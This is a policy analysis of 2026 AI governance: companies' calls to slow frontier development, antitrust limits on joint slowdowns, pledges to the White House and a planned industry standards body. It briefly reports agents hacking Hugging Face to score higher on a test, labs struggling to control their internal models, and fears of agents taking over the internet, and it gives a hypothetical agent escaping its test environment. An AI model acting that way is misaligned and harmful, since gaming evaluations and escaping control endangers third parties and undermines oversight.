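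The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

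OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce those bars, according to IT Brief UK.

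In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

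His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, to check both its models and whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify them.

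Only the first step was a promise. Amodei made the limits on speed depend on coordination and said that pacing did not mean halting training.

In early September, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that companies like his own would have to slow releases so that their controls could catch up (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and that the world needed global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke at the same session, and their proposals included international testing standards (Open Magazine, *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN*, 2026). President Trump objected to the global approach (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

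### What the companies have done since

| Promise in 2026 | Condition | Visible result by December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to slow down or pause (June) | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same | No joint slowdown |
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access (September) | None | METR is working inside the company |
| OpenAI gives evaluators the same access (September) | None | Four narrower agreements |
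| OpenAI slows down (September) | Controls need time to catch up | No clear change in its releases |

Both companies have kept releasing stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month, though both restricted who could use them. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, Anthropic could halve its pace and still move about as fast as it did in mid-2025. Altman's promise is particularly hard to check, because outsiders don't know how fast OpenAI would have gone without it.

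The companies may be holding back models that the public hasn't heard of. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a company delays a model's release but uses the model to build its successor, the delay does not slow its research.

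In November, Amodei proposed putting the slowdown into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hopes to formalise these later. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

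He also describes how one company's practices can spread without an agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Altman offered evaluators access within days of Amodei's offer, which shows that a rival can match a promise quickly, whatever the reason.

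But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Amodei concedes that this influence is greatest for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Recruits are more likely to reward a company for giving evaluators access than for giving up its lead.

### Why warnings are easier to defend than slowdowns

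Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies' reasons don't matter.

Suppose Firm A tells Firm B about a jailbreak. Both can still sell whatever they like, and B's product may improve, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they instead agree not to release a new model before June, or not to train one with more than a set amount of computing power, customers have less to choose from, and a court could treat the deal as an illegal limit on output. Sharing information also becomes risky if A includes its planned prices or release dates, because B could use them to avoid competing.

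Companies that agree to slow down or stop competing may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. An American engineering association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A court might be more lenient when the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But few company lawyers would want to take that risk, since a company that loses pays three times the damages.

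In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and resume once they have made it safe. Felstead compares the legal risk of its four versions:

| Version | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Its contract with an auditor that also tests its rivals | Uncertain |
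| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Features such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating make a pause dependable, but they are also evidence of an agreement. Similarly, OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but its assist clause also calls for helping a rival. That would require the rival's consent, and a court might see the result as an agreement to limit output.

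Customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in September 2026, accusing the companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei's essay and his rivals' favourable replies were public, but public statements alone don't prove an agreement, which a Section 1 claim requires.

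US authorities have been unsympathetic to a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Narrower help is possible. The FTC and the Justice Department no longer have general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they opened a public inquiry into the subject in 2026.

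EU law makes a similar distinction. In its 2023 rules on joint research, the European Commission recognises that competitors can speed up progress by combining complementary skills. But the EU treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", unless they meet strict conditions. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to the carmakers' work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. These companies had colluded to make their products worse, and AI companies would say they aim to do the opposite. Even so, the case shows that regulators can punish companies that have not fixed prices for agreeing to slow down technology.

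### Ways to make a joint slowdown legal

The most direct remedy is an exemption from antitrust law. Senators have tried to add one for AI to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Karpf asks why the industry should police itself when the man proposing the slowdown runs the leading company. An agreement to slow down could preserve that company's lead and give the companies an excuse to raise prices.

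Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption. One points to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Several would prefer guidance, including business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. These letters could reassure companies that want to share test results or agree on a common evaluation. But they don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so they offer much less protection for a pause.

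The US government could offer more by convening the talks itself. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, supervise their meetings and give them a legal defence against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An official who chairs the talks can stop a discussion of safety tests from turning into one about prices. But the companies would need a willing government, and the current one has so far been hostile to their request.

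Companies can also act in parallel without agreeing to anything. For example, Firm A might announce that it will delay any model that fails a certain test, and Firm B might later adopt the same rule for its own reasons. A promise to slow down only if B does would protect A better, but it is legally riskier because it looks like an offer to B. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, for publicly telling investors the terms on which it would end a price war.

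In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. This is probably true of testing and warnings. For a binding slowdown, Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies aren't conspiring when they obey it.

### Whether a slowdown would hand the lead to others

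If only the careful companies slow down, the others catch up. In January 2026 Amodei argued that authoritarian countries would keep going, and said he saw no way to persuade them to stop. His autumn plan relies partly on keeping them behind. He supports controls on chip exports to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

Companies in the lead can slow down to gain time for safety work, but if a follower keeps its speed, they can't gain more time than the length of their lead without losing it. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed by half. A follower at full speed catches up after 16 months. By then the leaders have made eight months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has given them eight extra months. If they cut their speed to a quarter, the follower catches up in less than 11 months, but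 they still gain eight months.

Chinese developers are only some months behind, so the year or two that Amodei wants would probably use up the whole lead. Export controls may extend the lead by slowing the followers. Better defences against distillation would also slow them, since a company that learns from its rivals' models has less to copy when those rivals hold back. If the lead can't be extended enough, China has to slow down too. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement to limit the speed of development.

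The objection is weaker if the race itself is the main danger. A company gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can control, and a Chinese company would have the same reason to fear such a system. The objection is stronger if the leaders' precautions work and the followers' don't. In June, Anthropic itself warned that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

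### How companies could check on each other

Tens of thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but no company stopped. None could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause address this problem by requiring several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms and verify that the others have stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

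Evaluators inside the companies could do some of the checking. They can look at training records and ask what a large block of chips is being used for, then tell rivals whether a company is within the limit without revealing its methods. This works only if a company lets evaluators in, and Chinese developers have made no such arrangement with METR.

Countries that don't trust each other's auditors could monitor the chips used to train AI. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales to prevent training on hidden hardware.

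This kind of monitoring is best at catching large training runs. It is less useful against recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, because AI agents that search for better training methods may run on the same chips as agents that serve customers. An inspector who only counts chips could miss this research. Enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore also require someone who can see what the agents are working on, which is much more intrusive.

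## Pledges to governments, from 2023 to the White House accord of 2026

AI companies that hesitate to sign safety agreements with each other have repeatedly made the same promises to a government. This probably carries less antitrust risk than a contract between rivals, at least when the promises are about testing rather than slowing development. It also lets everyone see what each company has promised. In the stag hunt, Firm B's promise makes Firm A more confident that B will be careful, but only if companies tend to keep such promises.

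### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both their own staff and outsiders
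2. share information about risks with governments and with each other
3. protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
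8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The first version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying to them. The September version compared each new model with the company's own best model instead.

The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but this did not cancel the companies' promises. Four of the first seven signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum within days of signing. This fits the second commitment, though they may have been planning it anyway.

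### How well the companies kept them

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

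| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |
| **Average** | **53%** |

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership made them more careful, because companies that already worked on safety had more reason to join. Among the members, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned by letting the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models.

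The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%. (The study also gives a figure of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports support the lower one.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some may have had good defences and kept quiet about them, since a detailed description could help a thief. Secrecy doesn't make sense for rewards for reporting flaws, because people have to know about a reward to respond to it, yet the average there was only 34%.

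The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made content, but this overstates the companies' performance because half of them made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. The later tests of C2PA also show that a developer can adopt a marking standard while most viewers still see no label.

The 53% average is therefore the share of promises for which the companies gave public evidence, not the share they kept. The study also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but these reports also help advertise the models. A rival deciding whether to trust these companies has much the same problem, because it can't rely on precautions without evidence that they exist.

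Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also want pledges to fit each company's role in the industry and to let the public verify the results.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, as Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols* notes. Besides the main American developers, they included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu AI in China. Each framework was to explain how the company would test its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

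Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date as well and finished the framework in August 2025. Mistral and Zhipu AI had published no framework by the deadline.

The leading American companies mostly kept this promise, perhaps because anyone could check whether a document existed by a certain date. But each company decided what its framework required. OpenAI added an exception for careless rivals in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in 2026. A deadline for publication couldn't prevent these changes, since both companies still had published frameworks afterward.

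### Government testing before release

A government that tests a model itself doesn't have to take the company's word for the result. In late 2024, OpenAI let the US and British AI safety institutes test its o1 model before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges the American institute gave it, compared with 35% for the best older model. The institutes told OpenAI their findings before o1 came out on 5 December and published a summary on 18 December. They warned that their time had been limited and that a version of o1 better at using tools might have scored higher.

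Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a more formal but much more secretive process. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it has three stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified process that measures hacking ability.
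2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of important systems.

This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government tests the model first and helps decide who gets it next. A May draft allowed up to 90 days for the test, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but the order rules out mandatory licensing.

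The process covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers. The order also doesn't provide for testing before a company starts using a model internally, and the period of internal use is what most worries Apollo Research.

The threshold for a covered model is classified. The framework that fills in the other details is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reports that several large technology companies went to Washington on 4 August to review it, and Fortune (2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

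Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports that the companies could not scan or photograph the document, so they have largely had to work from memory. One of Axios's sources summed up the document's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The document contained no process for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Smaller developers have complained about the secrecy, which leaves them unsure whether the process applies to them. The secrecy also does little to build trust between rivals, because a test can't make Google more confident in OpenAI's precautions if Google doesn't know that the test took place or what the NSA found.

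Some secrecy is justified, since details of the hacking tests could help attackers, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. But the governance researcher Michelle De Mooy points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with secret methods of assessment. She suggests that the government at least publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Instead, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

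### Whether the testing is really voluntary

The government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order. De Mooy says that the resulting shutdown lasted 19 days and that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was limited to selected users for two weeks. Other developers could easily conclude that refusing a voluntary test would be worse for them than accepting it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the process a "de facto" licensing system in its title. The framework was still unpublished when that article appeared on 13 October.

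The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite concern. It warns that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. Both concerns can be justified at once, because a company may feel unable to refuse a test even though the public has no assurance that the test is thorough.

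OpenAI would have preferred CAISI to lead the testing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised CAISI's "sophisticated testing" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic already worked closely with it. He was less sure how closely the NSA would examine OpenAI's models. A company may favour an examiner it knows, but CAISI also has experience with risks other than hacking, since its predecessor tested o1 on biology and AI research.

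### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had proposed the accord and circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped win support for it. The industry largely wrote its own pledge, though administration officials helped shape the text.

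The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into computer systems they aren't supposed to enter.
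2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment and starts probing a hospital's computers. The controls should stop it. If they don't, the internal team should find out why. If managers tell the team to drop the matter, the auditor should notice the unexplained failure and report it to the board committee, which should insist on a repair. The design is sensible because it doesn't rely on any one group being honest and competent. Its weakness is that the company chooses the team, the auditor and usually the committee.

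Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Because xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, some reports name SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed on it. No Chinese developer signed the accord.

xAI's signature may matter most, because its rivals know so little about its precautions. If it really opens itself to an independent auditor, they will learn more from that than from another evaluator at Anthropic.

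Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no means of enforcement. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and three of them are planning a standards body of their own.

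### The first deadlines

The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December, the six companies met Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
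| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What counts as independent, and whether the public sees the result |

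The last of these is weaker than the others, because the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies face no penalty for missing any of the dates.

A careful company and a careless one could both meet the December deadlines. The careful one might give METR access to its unreleased models and let it publish its findings, while the careless one might sign a contract with a consulting firm to review a single model, with a private report due in two years. In the stag hunt, Firm A rushed when it thought Firm B was only 40% likely to be careful. Suppose A believes that a careful firm would certainly meet the deadlines and that a careless one would meet them 90% of the time. Learning that B has met them then raises A's estimate that B is careful to only about 43%,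 so A still rushes.

The accord's deadlines clearly improve on the 2023 commitments, since anyone should be able to tell on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The accord follows Wang and colleagues' other recommendations less closely. It gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as companies that mainly build models, and it does not guarantee the public a way to check the standards or the audits.

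Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in evaluators before the December meeting, so they have little more to do to meet the auditor deadline. The deadlines will be a better test of the signatories that have done less.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who doubted the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force. His presence may reassure companies that the FTC won't object if they discuss audits with each other. But it gives them no legal immunity, and customers can still sue.

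### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, largely lets companies write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release safety information about new models, and report certain serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their precautions while giving public bodies the power to verify them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

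Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every major model for help with biological weapons, and the developer skips the test to meet a launch date. Before SB 53, critics could only complain, but now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still weaken its framework first, if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. This gives companies some reason to promise less, because they can't be penalized for skipping a test they never promised.

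The penalty is also small. A model that earns $1 billion a month brings in $1 million in under 45 minutes. For a large company, the fine probably matters less than the publicity and the evidence that a violation might provide for other lawsuits.

The incident rules have gaps too. State laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face, according to Axios. California's law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or show a greater risk of catastrophe, and an agent that steals data may do neither. Ziosi argues that California will need to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents and to find better ways to evaluate models.

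The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet these duties, much as the later code does for marking AI-made content. A company that refuses to sign the July 2025 code has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

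Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code.

Meta rejected a European code backed by law and later drafted an American accord that wasn't, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. Meta had specific objections to the code, so its choices don't prove that it prefers promises it can break. But a company's signature is weaker evidence that it cares about safety when breaking the promise has no consequences.

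In the first example with two firms, each firm gained one point by rushing, whatever the other did. A penalty removes that incentive if its size times the chance of getting caught is more than one point. A four-point fine is enough if regulators catch more than a quarter of violations, but a half-point fine is too small even if they catch every one. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover also applies to developers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion, which could outweigh the profit from an early launch.

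### Voluntary rules or an act of Congress

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that the technology changes too quickly for legislation. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the principles in an earlier report by a House AI task force had already been "rendered obsolete". A law passed too early could lock in a test that models soon outgrow, while companies can change a voluntary standard within weeks and try several versions at once. Voluntary rules can also apply in several countries without their legislatures having to agree. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation, though it thinks important questions remain unanswered.

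Voluntary rules have the advantage of speed. The companies agreed on deadlines just over two months after signing the accord. But these rules apply only to companies that accept them, and the least careful companies have the most reason to refuse. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks. His point about the race is persuasive, because a rule that binds every competitor protects a careful company from losing customers to less careful ones.

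Several bills would turn parts of the voluntary system into law:

- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act**, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.
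- **The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act** would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. Its main concern is discrimination, not catastrophe.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training to decide which models it covers. A developer can calculate this figure in advance, which it can't do with the NSA's classified threshold. But De Mooy objects that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and a little extra training can make a model more dangerous without pushing it past the threshold. De Mooy would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely, and then test what those models can do.

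Some companies want legislation. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the executive order (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants legislation that would let governments restrict dangerous capabilities in stages, up to limiting a developer's access to computing power. It has a commercial interest in these rules, since the tests would mainly burden whichever developer is ahead. Still, Microsoft stayed out of a voluntary accord and then asked for binding rules, which is some evidence that not all firms see regulation as a threat.

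The record so far partly supports each side. The Seoul deadline got most leading developers to publish a framework without a law requiring it. But the average 2023 signatory could show evidence of keeping only about half of its promises, and neither that pledge nor the accord includes any means of dealing with a company that ignores it. A law could require every company to undergo audits and leave the technical standards to a body that can update them.

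President Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, so a bill would become law only if he changed his mind or two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. By then, the accord's signatories should have hired their auditors, and those that have will lose little from a law that makes their competitors do the same.

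## A standards body run by the companies, and what such bodies did in other industries

The White House accord gives its signatories until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, but doesn't specify who qualifies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that could settle this, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, writing rules for the industry that funds it. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical makers have all tried some form of self-regulation, with very different results.

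### From a public body to a private one

The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted the United States to create a body to test the most capable models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The industry would pay most of the costs, and the federal government would oversee the body. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

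Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members should hold most of the board seats. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

Rivals received the proposal unusually well. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*. Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

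The White House worked on its own version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, would have overseen the new body. In mid-August officials described the plan to President Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in July that Hassabis's idea had merit. By late August he was promoting a weaker alternative, in which an industry group would give models voluntary ratings like those for films, according to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, a Chinese news report. Industry would have run either one, according to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026).

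The public version then stalled, and accounts differ on why. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

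Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a safety standards body before Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

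OpenAI confirmed much less than the later reports describe. The name, the launch date, the lack of government oversight and the list of tasks come from unnamed people. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the general idea in July. When reporters asked about the White House plan, Anthropic declined to give an official position and Google did not reply. The three companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules.

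### What the Authority would do

李 lists four planned tasks:

- **Testing before release.** The Authority would support tests by outside organisations before a company deploys a model.
- **Incident reports.** It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- **Past promises.** It would spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary commitments they have already made.
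- **Auditors.** It would set the qualifications for people and organisations that audit models or the companies themselves.

The third task could matter a lot, because a careful company and a careless one can both claim to have kept the same vague promise. If companies have promised to test whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a common standard could specify which version to test, for how long, and what to publish. Each company would then know what its rivals' promises required.

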